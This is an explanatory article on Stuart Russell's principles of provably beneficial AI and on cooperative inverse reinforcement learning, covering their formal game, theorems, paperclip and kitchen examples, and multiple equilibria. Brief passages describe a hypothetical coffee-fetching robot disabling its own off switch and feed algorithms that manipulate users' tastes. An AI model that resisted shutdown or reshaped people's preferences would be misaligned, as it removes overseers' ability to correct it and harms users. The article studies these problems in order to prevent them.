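# The principles of provably beneficial AI and their formal model, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

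## What are the three principles, and what do they leave open?

Provably beneficial AI is an approach to designing artificial intelligence in which a machine has no objective of its own and works to satisfy human preferences that it does not fully know. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the field's standard textbook, has argued for the approach since 2016, at greatest length in *Human Compatible* (2019). The approach consists of three short principles in ordinary English and a mathematical game called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), which are easy to confuse. In the game, a person and a robot receive the same payoff, but only the person knows what that payoff depends on. The game is exact because it makes assumptions about much that the broader principles leave open. A theorem about the game therefore may not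 hold for every machine that follows the principles, and a flaw in the game may not be a flaw in the principles.

### The standard model

In *Human Compatible*, Russell uses the term "standard model" for the usual way of building AI, in which people specify an objective, put it into a machine, and let the machine optimize it. Control engineers work this way when they minimize a cost function, and so do statisticians when they minimize a loss. The standard model rests on a definition of intelligence: an agent (in AI, anything that perceives and acts) is intelligent to the extent that its actions are likely to achieve its objectives. Machines, unlike humans, have no objectives of their own, so people have to supply them.

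Russell objects that nobody can reliably supply a machine with the right objectives. He takes the point from the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who had watched a program learn to play checkers better than its creator. Wiener warned in 1960 that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. King Midas, for example, asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and he starved. While machines were weak, such mistakes were easy to fix, because the designer could switch the machine off, correct the objective and try again. A capable machine can prevent this. In *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, an article for Scientific American in June 2016, Russell described a robot whose only directive is to fetch coffee. It can't fetch the coffee once someone has switched it off, so disabling its own switch raises its chance of success, even if nobody has programmed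 it with an instinct for survival.

Russell's everyday example is the software that selects items for a social media feed. It typically maximizes click-through, the probability that the user clicks on what appears. The software can raise that probability by showing people things they like, or by changing people so that their tastes are more predictable and they are easier to serve. Russell holds that users with more extreme political views are more predictable. The book lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences. His later article, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, makes the better, more careful claim that the effect "may be contributing" to polarization. Whatever the political history, the case against the standard model needs two premises: that people can seldom write down what they want completely and correctly, and that a sufficiently capable machine will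 act to keep them from correcting the error.

Russell accepts the standard model where the first premise fails, as in Go, where the rules state the objective. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) describes the standard model as an extreme special case of his own, suited to tasks in which people can specify everything that matters that the machine can affect. For other tasks, he proposes a different definition of success, under which a machine is beneficial to the extent that its actions are likely to achieve *our* objectives.

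### Utility, reward and belief

Both the principles and the game rest on a small stock of ideas from economics and statistics.

The *expected value* of a gamble is the average of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Russell compares a certain $10,000,000 with a 1 percent chance of $1,000,000,100. The gamble's expected value is $10,000,001, a dollar more than the sure thing, but hardly anyone would take it. In the eighteenth century, Daniel Bernoulli explained such choices by proposing that people weigh *utility*, the desirability of an outcome to the person concerned, and that each further dollar adds less of it. Russell asked his graduate students what chance of a billion dollars would make them give up a guaranteed ten million, and they answered about 50 percent. For them, a gamble with an expected value of $500 million therefore had about the same expected utility as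 a guaranteed $10 million.

Nobody can observe utility directly, so an observer has to infer it from choices. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed when this makes sense. If a person's preferences satisfy a few axioms, she chooses as if she were maximizing the expected value of some utility function. One of the axioms is transitivity: whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. She doesn't have to calculate anything. For example, a cyclist without brakes maximizes expected utility when she chooses to hit one wall at ten miles per hour rather than another at twenty.

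Utility concerns how things go from now on, over a whole future. A *reward function* breaks it into steps. In the notation of Russell, in *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, R(s, a, s′) is the immediate reward for moving from state s to state s′ by way of action a. The utility of a future is then the sum of its rewards, usually with later ones discounted:

U = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

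where γ is a number between 0 and 1. In backgammon the reward is zero at every move until the last, when it lies somewhere between −192 and +192. The utility of a position halfway through is far harder to state, because it averages over every roll of the dice still to come. This tidy sum depends on an extra assumption, stationarity: if two futures begin with the same event, a person who prefers one of them beforehand still prefers it after the event. Rationality does not require that, and as *Human Compatible* concedes, it excludes people whose preferences change over time.

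A *policy* is a rule that determines what an agent does, given what it has observed. Reinforcement learning, a branch of AI, starts from a reward function and searches for a policy that collects as much expected reward as possible. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) starts from behavior and looks for the reward function that would explain it. Russell came to the idea in 1997, when he and two colleagues who studied how fruit flies and cockroaches move wanted to train a simulated insect to move like a real one. Reinforcement learning needed a reward signal, but they had only the insects' behavior and did not know what the insects were optimizing.

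The inference usually takes a Bayesian form. The observer begins with a *prior*, a probability for each reward function it considers possible, and revises it in the light of what it sees. The revised probabilities are the *posterior*. In the book's example, a robot named Robbie wonders whether a woman named Harriet cares about having an aisle seat, and sees her accept the window seat the airline assigned without opening the seat map. Some invented numbers show the mechanism. Let Robbie start at even odds. Suppose that a person who cares about the aisle would accept the window seat so casually one time in ten, and a person who doesn't care, eight times in ten. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by the probability of the evidence and rescales:

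P(cares | accepts) = (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.11

Robbie's probability that Harriet cares has dropped from 50 percent to 11 percent. None of the numbers in the calculation came from Harriet's behavior.

Pieter Abbeel and colleagues successfully used IRL to teach model helicopters aerobatics. Copying an expert pilot's control movements failed, because conditions never repeat exactly. An algorithm that inferred what the pilot was trying to do flew better than the pilot, whose reactions were slower. But the pilot had a narrow task and was good at it, so inferring the goal was much easier than inferring what somebody wants from life.

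### The wording and where it came from

*Human Compatible* states three principles. The first is that "the machine's only objective is to maximize the realization of human preferences." The second is that "the machine is initially uncertain about what those preferences are." The third is that "the ultimate source of information about human preferences is human behavior."

Russell took about three years to reach this wording. His 2016 article in Scientific American has "human values" where the book has "human preferences", and its third principle requires only that the machine be able to learn about those values by observing the choices people make. His January 2017 slides, *Provably Beneficial AI*, still used "values" and called human behavior the "best source" of information about them. In his TED talk three months later, *3 principles for creating safer AI* (2017), the robot learned "primarily"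 by observing choices. The word "ultimate" first appeared in the book.

The change from "values" to "preferences" is mostly a clarification. Russell had already told the TED audience that by values he meant whatever people would prefer their lives to be like. He explains in the book that the older word kept suggesting morality to readers, when he also meant preferences about things like pizza. The change from "best" to "ultimate" alters the meaning more. A designer who treats behavior as the best source of information about preferences could still consult others, such as a moral theory or a brain scan. If behavior is the ultimate source, any other evidence counts only through its connection with what people do or would do.

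The mathematical model predates the final wording of the three principles. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, including Russell, 2016) motivates the model with Wiener's warning and two flaws in plain IRL. First, a robot that learned a person's reward function and adopted it as its own would try to get coffee for itself in the morning. Second, plain IRL assumes that the person acts as though no robot were watching, so it doesn't allow for the person teaching the robot. The paper has a simple fix for the first flaw, which is to give the robot the fixed objective of optimizing reward *for the human*. Russell later retold this passage in his essay on provably beneficial AI, adding that the fix is "the first principle given above" and that CIRL "instantiates all three principles".

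The principles and CIRL developed in parallel from inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), and nobody derived CIRL from a finished version of the principles. CIRL is one model that fits the principles, and others could too.

### Preferences between whole lives

Russell's first principle uses "preferences" in a much broader sense than tastes. Suppose you could watch two films, each showing a life you might lead, in such detail that watching was like living it. You could then say which life you preferred, or that you did not mind. Your preferences are your answers to all such comparisons. They extend as far into the future as your concerns do, and they include whatever you care about in other people's lives. Russell describes them more technically as preferences "among lotteries over complete futures", since real choices have uncertain results.

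No one has ever made such a comparison, and Russell calls the notion an idealization. He also notes that for the most urgent purpose, keeping machines from causing a catastrophe, it is enough that adults could recognize a catastrophic future if someone described it in detail. That weaker premise is far easier to accept, but it doesn't help a machine choose among the many futures that are not catastrophes.

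The broad definition has some odd results, which Russell accepts. People can have preferences about the help itself. Someone may want to finish a climb only if he does it unaided, and would rather fail than have a machine carry him up, so the machine should leave him alone. Animals count only through human preferences, which already include concern for them. Russell argues that a machine that went beyond this would give animals more weight than humans do. He points out that if every living animal had equal weight in the machine's objective, Antarctic krill would together count fifty thousand times as much as humanity. This argument will not satisfy readers who think animals matter whether or not people care about them, and the first principle is not neutral on that question.

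Because of the word "only" in the first principle, the machine places no value on its own survival for its own sake. In an interview for 80,000 Hours' *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*, Russell contrasted this with the third of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which orders a robot to protect its own existence. Russell regards that law as unnecessary. A machine that serves human preferences already has reason to avoid damage when damage would make it useless or leave its owner with a repair bill. A separate preference for survival would only add an incentive that might conflict with human preferences.

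### Uncertainty at the start

*Human Compatible* calls the second principle, uncertainty about the objective, the key to the whole approach. A machine that is certain of its objective has nothing to learn from people's protests, because it has already computed the best plan for that objective. If the machine is uncertain, protests are evidence that its plan is bad. It therefore has a reason to defer, which in this literature means letting a person decide, correct the machine or switch it off.

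Uncertainty produces this effect only if the robot can learn more about what the owner wants, so the second principle depends on the third. Suppose a robot could repaint a fence and thinks the owner is equally likely to value the result at +10 or −6. The average is +2. If no further evidence could ever arrive, the robot should paint, exactly as it would with a fixed objective under which the job was worth +2. Russell makes the general point that a designer can replace uncertain objectives with their average if nothing will ever resolve the uncertainty, but not if evidence could still arrive. If the robot can ask first without losing any value, it paints only when the answer is yes, and the owner's answer raises the expected value from +2 to 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5.

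AI researchers had accepted since the 1980s that machines must cope with uncertainty about the state of the world. Yet nearly all of them, including Russell, went on treating the objective as known, which he finds hard to explain. The exceptions he notes are researchers who worked on preference elicitation, the study of how to learn what people want by offering them choices.

The second principle is a design requirement that the machine's probabilities reflect its ignorance of human preferences. No machine begins with a complete copy of those preferences, but that doesn't guarantee it will be uncertain about them. A builder can easily give a machine a wrong objective and no uncertainty about it, as in the standard model.

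The principle requires the machine to be uncertain only "initially" and sets no minimum for its uncertainty afterwards. The 2016 version in Scientific American added that the machine "may never achieve complete certainty", but that is a prediction rather than a rule, and the book's wording of the principle omits it. At the TED conference, the host, Chris Anderson, asked what would stop a very intelligent machine from deciding that knowledge is better than ignorance and rewriting its goals. Russell replied that the machine is supposed to learn, and that it will become more certain only as it becomes more correct. This is true if the machine's starting assumptions are sound, which the three principles don't guarantee.

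### Behavior as anchor and as evidence

One purpose of the third principle is to give the word "preference" a definite meaning. Russell assumes that choices are connected with preferences in some way, possibly a very complicated one. He argues that if a supposed preference made no difference to any choice a person makes, or would make in any imaginable situation, it is hard to see what it could mean to say that she has it. Hypothetical choices matter because some preferences may never affect what a person actually does. A prisoner's preference for the seaside may never show in his actions, but he would go there if someone opened the door.

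The other job is to supply evidence. Hypothetical choices can't do this, because a machine can observe only what actually happens, so Russell defines "behavior" very broadly. His list in *If We Succeed* includes choices, commands, permissions, inaction, artifacts and social structures. Books and films record people doing things and other people getting upset about it. Even Sumerian records of copper traded for barley reveal something about what people wanted. So does the arrangement of a house. An alien who visited Earth while everyone was on holiday could infer from vases placed in the middle of tables, rather than at the edge, that their owners did not want them to break.

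*Human Compatible* warns against taking such material at face value, since it includes propaganda and politicians' statements. A machine should treat what people tell it as moves in a game, made for a purpose, and in some games people gain by lying. On this reading, an instruction is more behavior from which to infer preferences, and the machine has no separate duty to obey it.

Reading "behavior" this broadly protects the principle from the complaint that people's purchases and clicks reveal little about what they want, but it also means the principle excludes very little. If a vase on a table counts as behavior, so does almost anything else a machine could use to learn about human preferences. The principle still requires the machine to learn them from people, not from a list its designers wrote in advance.

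Under the third principle, a machine learns people's preferences from their behavior without imitating that behavior. Many people worry that such a machine will pick up human vices, but Russell compares it to criminologists, who study criminals without becoming criminals. He gives the example of a corrupt official who demands bribes for building permits because his salary will not pay for his children's education. A machine that infers the official's preferences would learn that he badly wants his children to be educated, and would look for ways to help that do not harm anyone else, rather than learn to take bribes itself.

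The example shows that inferring a motive is different from copying an act, as it was for the helicopter, but it makes the inference look easier than it is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that many reward functions will usually fit the same observed behavior. The official's behavior also fits a plain liking for money, so the machine needs further evidence, perhaps on how he spends it, or prior knowledge of what parents are like. The harmless solution comes from counting the preferences of the people who pay the bribes, not from anything in the official's own behavior. Russell also grants that the method may have to treat people differently if they actively prefer that others suffer.

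### A guide for developers

*Human Compatible* stresses that the three principles are meant to guide researchers and developers, and are not laws for AI systems to follow. Because there are three of them and they concern robots, readers tend to take them for an update of Asimov's laws, but a note in the book says the parallel is entirely coincidental. The same section of notes cites the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued in 2004 that programming a few great moral principles directly into a machine was a sure road to ruin.

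Developers use the three principles to choose the problem that the machine will solve, rather than programming them in directly. The deferential behavior should then follow from solving that problem well. Anderson asked whether it would be enough to hard-wire one law, that the machine always complies when any human tries to switch it off. Russell called this a terrible idea and raised the case of a self-driving car with a five-year-old inside. A fixed rule of obedience would let the child stop the car anywhere, whereas a machine that treated the child's command as evidence about what people want could give it little weight.

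Russell is also asked whose values he plans to install in machines, and he answers that he plans to install none. Under his proposal, a machine would learn to predict which life each person would prefer, and in principle it could keep separate models for billions of people. He notes that Facebook already maintained more than two billion individual profiles.

### What the principles leave open

The three principles leave open several questions that anyone must settle to build a machine based on them, or to prove a theorem about one. An *auxiliary assumption* is anything a model adds to settle these questions. Four important ones follow.

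The first principle refers to human preferences as though they formed a single quantity, which leaves open whose preferences count and how to combine them. For now, Russell treats everyone equally, which he likens to early utilitarianism, and he admits that this needs many caveats, especially about people not yet born. Two jokes in his TED talk show how much a machine's behavior depends on the weight it gives each person's preferences. In one, an assistant has the secretary-general's plane delayed so that its owner can attend a forgotten anniversary dinner. In the other, a household robot refuses to cook for its hungry owner and leaves for South Sudan, where people need help more. Each machine maximizes the realization of human preferences under some way of adding them up.

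The journalist Nathan Gardels objected that human beings share no single conception of the good life. In *Human-Compatible AI*, Gardels reports Russell's reply that a machine which maximized the sum of everyone's utilities would automatically reflect that variety. Russell argued that an action affecting only one community would follow that community's preferences, and an action affecting two would require a trade-off, whoever made the decision. This answers the charge that he wants to impose one set of values, but it does not resolve the trade-off. Adding utilities requires a common scale for different people's satisfactions, and Russell lists comparing different people's preferences among the unsolved problems.

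The third principle leaves open how rational people are. Someone who loses a chess game has made at least one bad move, and a machine that assumed perfect play would conclude that he wanted to lose. The machine needs a model of how preferences turn into behavior, mistakes included. In the example of Harriet's window seat, suppose she is always in a hurry, so that she would accept the assigned seat eight times in ten even if she cared about the aisle. Both hypotheses then predict her acceptance equally well, so Robbie's probability that she cares about the aisle stays at 50 percent instead of falling to 11.

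The second principle requires a machine to be "initially uncertain" about human preferences, but it leaves the machine's prior open. A machine that is 99 percent sure meets the requirement, as does one that divides its belief between two possibilities that are both wrong. If Robbie had begun 99 percent sure that Harriet cares about the aisle, the same evidence would have left him about 93 percent sure. The problem is more serious if Harriet wants to sit near the exit and Robbie's prior gives that hypothesis a probability of zero. Bayes' rule updates a probability by multiplying it, so this one will stay at zero however long he watches her. The set of hypotheses that the prior treats as possible is its *support*, and the second principle does not require the support to include the truth.

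The third principle describes a machine that learns from a person, but not what the person does once she knows it is learning. She may start acting to inform it. What her action means then depends on how she expects the machine to interpret it, and the correct interpretation depends on that expectation. Pushing an empty cup across the table could mean "fill this" or "take this away", and either convention works if both parties use it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate the best that a human and a robot could do if they had coordinated perfectly beforehand, and leave the case of several equally good conventions to future work.

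## What does cooperative inverse reinforcement learning add to the principles?

CIRL turns the three principles into a game whose best strategies a computer can calculate, at least for small cases. To define the game, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had to decide how many people there are, what they know about themselves, what the robot believes at the start and how each player expects the other to act, almost all of which the principles leave open. The game also describes how a person should behave when a machine is trying to learn from her, which the principles don't cover. Often she should teach it, even if that means doing her own job slightly worse.

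### The definition

A CIRL game has two players, a human H and a robot R, and these parts:

- S, the set of states that the world can be in
- Aᴴ and Aᴿ, the actions open to the human and to the robot
- T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ), the probability that the world moves from state s to state s′ when the players take actions aᴴ and aᴿ
- Θ, the set of possible values of the reward parameter θ, which fixes what the human wants
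- R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), the reward for a step, which depends on the state, both actions and θ
- P₀(s₀, θ), a probability distribution over the starting state and θ together
- γ, the discount factor, between 0 and 1

The game begins with a starting state and a θ drawn from P₀. The human sees θ and the robot does not. At every step, both players see the current state and choose their actions. Both receive the same reward, each sees what the other did, and T determines the next state. The robot's policy can depend only on what has happened so far, while the human's can also depend on θ. An optimal policy pair maximizes the expected discounted sum of rewards, averaged over P₀.

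The reward measures how well the robot has done, but the robot never sees the reward values, since they would reveal much of θ. It sees the human's behavior instead. The objectives don't need to mention learning by the robot or teaching by the human, because both activities raise the reward that the two share.

Economists study a similar problem, in which an employer designs incentives for an employee. The employee has his own desires, so the two may conflict even if each knows exactly what the other wants. In CIRL the players differ only in what they know. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues hold that misalignment in AI comes entirely from this difference in knowledge. That is true within the game, where the robot pursues the human's reward by assumption.

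### Which parts come from the principles?

Three features of the game correspond to the three principles. The rest are auxiliary assumptions.

| In the game | In the three principles | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Both players get the same reward, and the robot has no other payoff | The machine's only objective is human preferences | First principle |
| θ is hidden from the robot, which starts from a prior | The machine is initially uncertain | Second principle |
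| The robot learns about θ by watching what the human does | Human behavior is the ultimate source of information | Third principle |
| There is one human | Any number of people | Auxiliary |
| The human knows θ exactly | No requirement that people know their own preferences | Auxiliary |
| θ never changes | No requirement that preferences stay fixed | Auxiliary |
| Preferences are a discounted sum of rewards | Preferences between whole futures | Auxiliary |
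| Chance draws θ from P₀, and both players know P₀ | No rule about where the prior comes from or who knows it | Auxiliary |
| Both players see the whole state and each other's actions | No requirement about what either can see | Auxiliary |
| The players follow an optimal pair of policies, agreed before the human sees θ | No rule about how people act or what they agree on | Auxiliary |

Even the second principle matches the definition only loosely. The definition allows any P₀, including one that puts all its probability on a single θ, in which case the robot has nothing to learn and the game reduces to the standard model. The third principle matches a little better than it seems to. Because P₀ covers the starting state and θ together, the state the robot finds the world in can itself be evidence about θ, as the vases in the middle of the table were for the alien.

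Several of the auxiliary assumptions depend on each other. To teach the robot, the human has to know what it currently believes. In CIRL she does, because she knows the robot's prior and has seen everything it has seen. The only information they don't share is θ. If the robot had a private camera, or a prior that she could only guess at, she would have to form beliefs about its beliefs, and the robot would have to form beliefs about hers.

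The assumption about P₀ is stronger than it first appears, because the true θ is drawn from the same distribution that the robot uses as its prior. The prior is therefore correct by construction. The true θ always lies in its support, and over many games, values assigned a 10 percent probability occur 10 percent of the time. In the published reviews of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' paper, one referee found it strange that both players should know this distribution, and suggested that P₀ might simply be the robot's prior belief. That reading is closer to the second principle, which describes the machine's uncertainty rather than a random draw of human beings. But it no longer guarantees that the prior is correct, and the human still has to know the prior.

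The last row of the table matters most for what follows. The players in CIRL agree before the game starts on what every action will mean, just as bridge partners agree before the deal on what their bids will mean.

### From two players to one

The paper's first theorem is about how hard it is to find the optimal pair. It involves a standard problem called a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, in which one agent acts in a world whose next state depends only on the present state and the agent's action. The agent can't see the whole state, so it assigns a probability to each possible state. These probabilities make up its *belief*, which it updates as observations come in.

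*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) gives an example in a kitchen. A human wants either a sandwich (two portions of bread and one of meat) or tomato soup (one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes), but can't tell the robot which. At each step, the human and the robot each prepare one portion of an ingredient or do nothing. If the human chose ingredients by a fixed habit that ignored the robot, she would be part of its environment, and the robot would face a POMDP with the recipe as the hidden part of the state. In CIRL, she may instead choose tomatoes because of what the robot will conclude from that choice. This makes her a second agent, and problems with several agents who have different information are generally far harder to solve, because the time that general algorithms need for them grows doubly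 exponentially.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that CIRL avoids the worst of this. For every CIRL game there is a single-agent POMDP, with |S| × |Θ| hidden states, in which the agent can achieve the same reward as any pair of policies in the game. This agent is an imaginary coordinator who sees only what both players see. At each step the coordinator picks an action for the robot and a *decision rule* for the human, such as "tomatoes if you want soup, bread if you want a sandwich". The human applies the rule to her own θ.

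One of the referees objected that the robot could not simulate such a coordinator, which also has to choose the human's rule. Hadfield-Menell (2021) answers the objection with a fuller proof in his doctoral dissertation, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*. The coordinator uses only public information, so both players can simulate it and each can carry out their own half of its instructions. Conversely, the coordinator can reproduce any pair of policies by issuing, at each step, the rule and the action that those policies would produce. Some optimal pair of policies therefore depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ.

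The drawback is that the coordinator has many options at every step. It has |Aᴴ| raised to the power |Θ| possible rules for the human, and it can combine each with any of the robot's |Aᴿ| actions. If the human and the robot have four actions each and there are two recipes, that makes 4² × 4 = 64 options. With ten recipes it makes more than four million. Malik and colleagues avoid most of this computation with an algorithm that plans backwards from the last step. When it considers a plan for the robot, it already has the numbers needed to work out the human's best reply for each θ, so it can discard all her other rules. Hadfield-Menell reports tests on very small cooking problems. With two ingredients and three recipes, the new algorithm cut the computing time from about 395 seconds to 0.11. With four recipes, the older method ran out of memory and the new one took 0.16 seconds.

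### The paperclip game

The other two theorems concern a simpler, two-stage version of CIRL. The human and the robot first take turns while the robot learns, and then the robot works alone. The paper's example, which *Human Compatible* retells with Harriet and Robbie, is small enough to solve by hand.

Harriet wants paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ dollars to her and a staple 1 − θ dollars. Robbie's prior for θ is uniform between 0 and 1. Harriet moves first and makes two staples, one of each, or two paperclips. Robbie sees what she made, and then makes 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips. The payoff is the value to Harriet of everything they make.

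According to the second theorem, once the robot can learn nothing more, its best policy is to act as though θ equaled the mean of its posterior. The robot with a fence to repaint was a simple case. The proof relies on little more than the fact that the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. The theorem as stated also requires the reward to be linear in θ, as it is here. Suppose instead that θ is the room temperature a person wants, either 16 or 24 degrees, and any other temperature is useless to her. The mean falls between the two, so she would get no benefit from it. The robot should then maximize the average of the two reward functions, which means choosing the likelier temperature.

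What Robbie learns from Harriet's move depends on how she chooses it, but her best choice depends on what he will learn from it. One way to handle this circularity is to start by assuming that Harriet ignores Robbie. She then makes two staples if θ is below 0.5, two paperclips if it is above 0.5, and one of each if it is exactly 0.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this *demonstration by expert*, and ordinary IRL assumes it. Robbie's *best response*, the policy that does best against hers, is to make 90 staples if she makes two staples, 90 paperclips if she makes two paperclips, and 50 of each if she makes one of each.

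Now let Harriet respond to that Robbie. Her three moves lead to these totals:

- two staples: 92 staples, worth 92(1 − θ)
- one of each: 51 of each, worth 51θ + 51(1 − θ) = 51
- two paperclips: 92 paperclips, worth 92θ

At θ = 0.49, demonstrating like an expert earns 92 × 0.51 = 46.92, while making one of each earns 51. She gives up two cents of her own production and gains more than four dollars. She should switch from staples to one of each at the point where the two are worth the same:

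92(1 − θ) = 51, so θ = 41/92 ≈ 0.446

By symmetry, she should switch from one of each to paperclips at θ = 51/92 ≈ 0.554.

Robbie has no reason to change his policy. If he sees two staples, his posterior is uniform between 0 and 41/92, with a mean of about 0.22. Making 90 staples is then worth about $70 on average, against $50 for 50 of each. If he sees one of each, the mean is exactly 0.5, so 90 of either item would be worth $45 on average, which is less than the $50 for 50 of each. Neither player can now do better by changing policy alone, so their policies form a *Nash equilibrium*.

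This example proves the third theorem: in some games, the human's best response to a robot that expects an expert demonstration is not an expert demonstration. A robot that uses plain IRL therefore gives its user a reason not to behave as it assumes she will. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to teach the robot.

Averaged over the uniform prior, teaching raises the payoff by only 0.4 percent, from $69.00 when Harriet demonstrates like an expert to $69.27. Nearly all of the gain comes from the narrow band around 0.5. One referee asked whether the result arises only because Harriet and Robbie have different abilities. In this game it does, because if Robbie could make only what Harriet can, he would never do better than making two of the item she prefers, and he could learn which item that is from an expert demonstration.

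### Teaching a robot to navigate

The paper's experiment suggests that the theorem does not depend on such a difference in general. In the experiment, a simulated human steers a robot around a grid for the first half of the time, starting from the middle. The robot then starts from a random square and drives itself. The reward at each square is a weighted sum of either 3 or 10 features, each measuring closeness to a fixed point on the grid. θ is the list of weights, and the robot's prior for each weight is uniform between −1 and 1.

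Calculating the human's exact best response would be too slow, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use an approximation. From the true θ, they first calculate the feature totals φ_θ that the robot would expect to see. The human then picks the path τ that maximizes

φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

where φ(τ) is the feature total along the path. The first term is the reward that she collects on the way. The second penalizes a path that would give the robot the wrong idea, and η sets the balance between them. On a map with two good areas, the expert drives straight to the better one and stays there, so the robot learns little about the other. The teacher visits both.

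They ran both kinds of demonstration for 500 random reward parameters with each number of features. The main measure was *regret*, the reward the robot loses by acting on its estimate of θ instead of the true value. With 3 features, average regret fell from 11.3 after an expert demonstration to 0.2 after a teaching one. With 10 features, it fell from 16.1 to 4.3, although the average error in the robot's estimate of the rewards fell only from 15.3 to 13.3. The teaching demonstrations seem to have corrected the errors that mattered for driving and left many others uncorrected.

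These effects are large, but no people took part in the experiment. The human's role was filled by an algorithm that knows which learning method the robot uses and exploits it. A referee also asked whether the expert did badly because the robot saw only one path. That is plausible, since an expert who started from several places would have shown the robot more of the map.

A follow-up experiment varied how rational the robot expected the human to be. A robot that expected random behavior learned nothing from her path. One that expected perfect behavior also did badly, because many values of θ have the same best path and she had no way to show the robot which value was right. Regret was lowest in between, when the robot expected her to be good but not perfect, which left her room to teach by departing from the best path.

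The kitchen example shows how different teaching can be from ordinary work. In one optimal solution that Hadfield-Menell describes, the robot prepares meat first, which both recipes need. Meanwhile, a human who wants soup prepares tomatoes, and a human who wants a sandwich does nothing. Doing nothing wastes a turn, but the robot can infer that she doesn't want soup, because otherwise she would have started on the tomatoes. In his simulations, this pair of policies produced the right dish every time. A robot using IRL, paired with a human who cooked as if alone, made the wrong dish up to half the time.

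### Is there only one solution?

An idle turn can mean "sandwich" only if both players know that it does. In *Human Compatible*, Russell says nobody has to supply that knowledge, because a robot that solves the game will discover what the human's actions mean. The book's main text supports this with two claims about the paperclip game, that there is "only one equilibrium solution" and that Robbie acts just as he would if he knew Harriet's preferences exactly. Two new, unpublished calculations show that neither claim is strictly true.

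Take uniqueness first. Suppose that Harriet makes two *paperclips* to ask for staples and two staples to ask for paperclips, and that Robbie reads her accordingly. If she makes two paperclips, he adds 90 staples, and the total is worth 2θ + 90(1 − θ) = 90 − 88θ. Making one of each still earns 51. She switches between them where

90 − 88θ = 51, so θ = 39/88 ≈ 0.443

and by symmetry she switches again at 49/88 ≈ 0.557. Robbie's reading is correct given how she behaves. If he sees two paperclips, he rightly concludes that θ is below 39/88 and makes staples. If Harriet went back to making what she wants more of, he would respond with 90 of the wrong thing. Neither can gain by changing alone, so the reversed code is an equilibrium as well.

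The reverse code is a slightly worse equilibrium because Harriet has to use her turn to make the item she values less, which lowers the average payoff from $69.27 to $68.28. Sensible players would prefer the direct code, and most people would find it more natural, but the definition of an equilibrium doesn't include these reasons for choosing it.

The second claim is nearly right. If Robbie knew θ, he would make 90 staples whenever 90(1 − θ) is more than 50, which means θ is below 4/9 ≈ 0.4444. In the equilibrium he makes 90 staples whenever θ is below 41/92 ≈ 0.4457. Between those two values he makes staples although 50 of each would be worth more, and he makes the same mistake with paperclips between 51/92 and 5/9. For example, at θ = 0.445 Harriet doesn't tell him to make 50 of each, because she would have to give up 11 cents of her own production to make his output worth only 5 cents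 more. The two bands together cover about 1/414 of the prior, and Robbie's error never costs more than 11 cents. Russell's broader point that Robbie can serve Harriet well without learning θ exactly still holds.

The lack of a unique equilibrium matters more. Russell describes Robbie as provably beneficial to Harriet on the stated assumptions and on the further assumption that she "is playing the game correctly". If the game had a single equilibrium, each player could calculate the one correct way to play. Because it has two, Robbie can solve the game perfectly and still not know which code Harriet is using.

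A robot that learns from a person's behavior by the wrong code can do worse than one that learns nothing. Suppose that Harriet uses the direct code and Robbie reads it by the reversed one, so that when she makes two staples, he makes 90 paperclips. On the same uniform prior, their average payoff is about $24.80, less than half the $51.50 they would average if he ignored her and always made 50 of each.

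### Who chooses the code?

An obvious fix is to have both players choose the equilibrium with the highest payoff. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in effect do this when they define the optimal pair. It works in the paperclip game, where the direct code's payoff is about a dollar higher than the next best code's, but it fails when several codes tie for the highest payoff.

Hadfield-Menell gives such a case in his dissertation. A human demonstrates a task to a robot on a map where lava plays no part, and the robot will later have to choose between a map with lava and one without. The human is equally likely to like or dislike lava, and the training map has several routes that are equally good for her. If she picks among them at random, the robot learns nothing about lava and has to guess. Neither player can improve on this alone, so it is an equilibrium. In a better equilibrium, she takes one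 route if she likes lava and another if she doesn't, and the robot always chooses correctly. But the two routes could just as well have the opposite meanings. Both codes are optimal, so the payoffs give no reason to prefer either, and a robot that assumes one code while the human uses the other will choose the wrong map every time.

Letting the players adapt to each other may not be enough. *General Cooperative Inverse RL Convergence*, a technical note from a workshop on specifying preferences, extends CIRL to worlds that the players see only in part. It gives conditions, which it calls "arguably very strong", under which the players come close to a Nash equilibrium. The note says this is a weak guarantee and leaves open how to make the equilibrium Pareto efficient, meaning that no alternative would make one player better off without making the other worse off. When both players have the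 same payoff, the open question is how they can find the best equilibrium instead of getting stuck in one like the random choice of routes.

A mismatch between the human's signals and what the robot expects is less dangerous when those signals also do useful work. Hadfield-Menell tested this in a kitchen with three ingredients and four recipes, pairing simulated humans with robots trained to expect various kinds of human. When the human taught, the pair made the right dish more than 90 percent of the time, averaged over the kinds of human the robots expected, even when she made random errors. When she cooked as if alone, they succeeded about 70 percent of the time if she was rational and about 40 percent if she was not. He explains that a teacher in the kitchen still has to care about making dinner, so her actions stay close to what a robot would expect anyway. In another game, where the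 human's actions only inform the robot, he finds that a mismatch can, in the worst case, give her the lowest possible reward.

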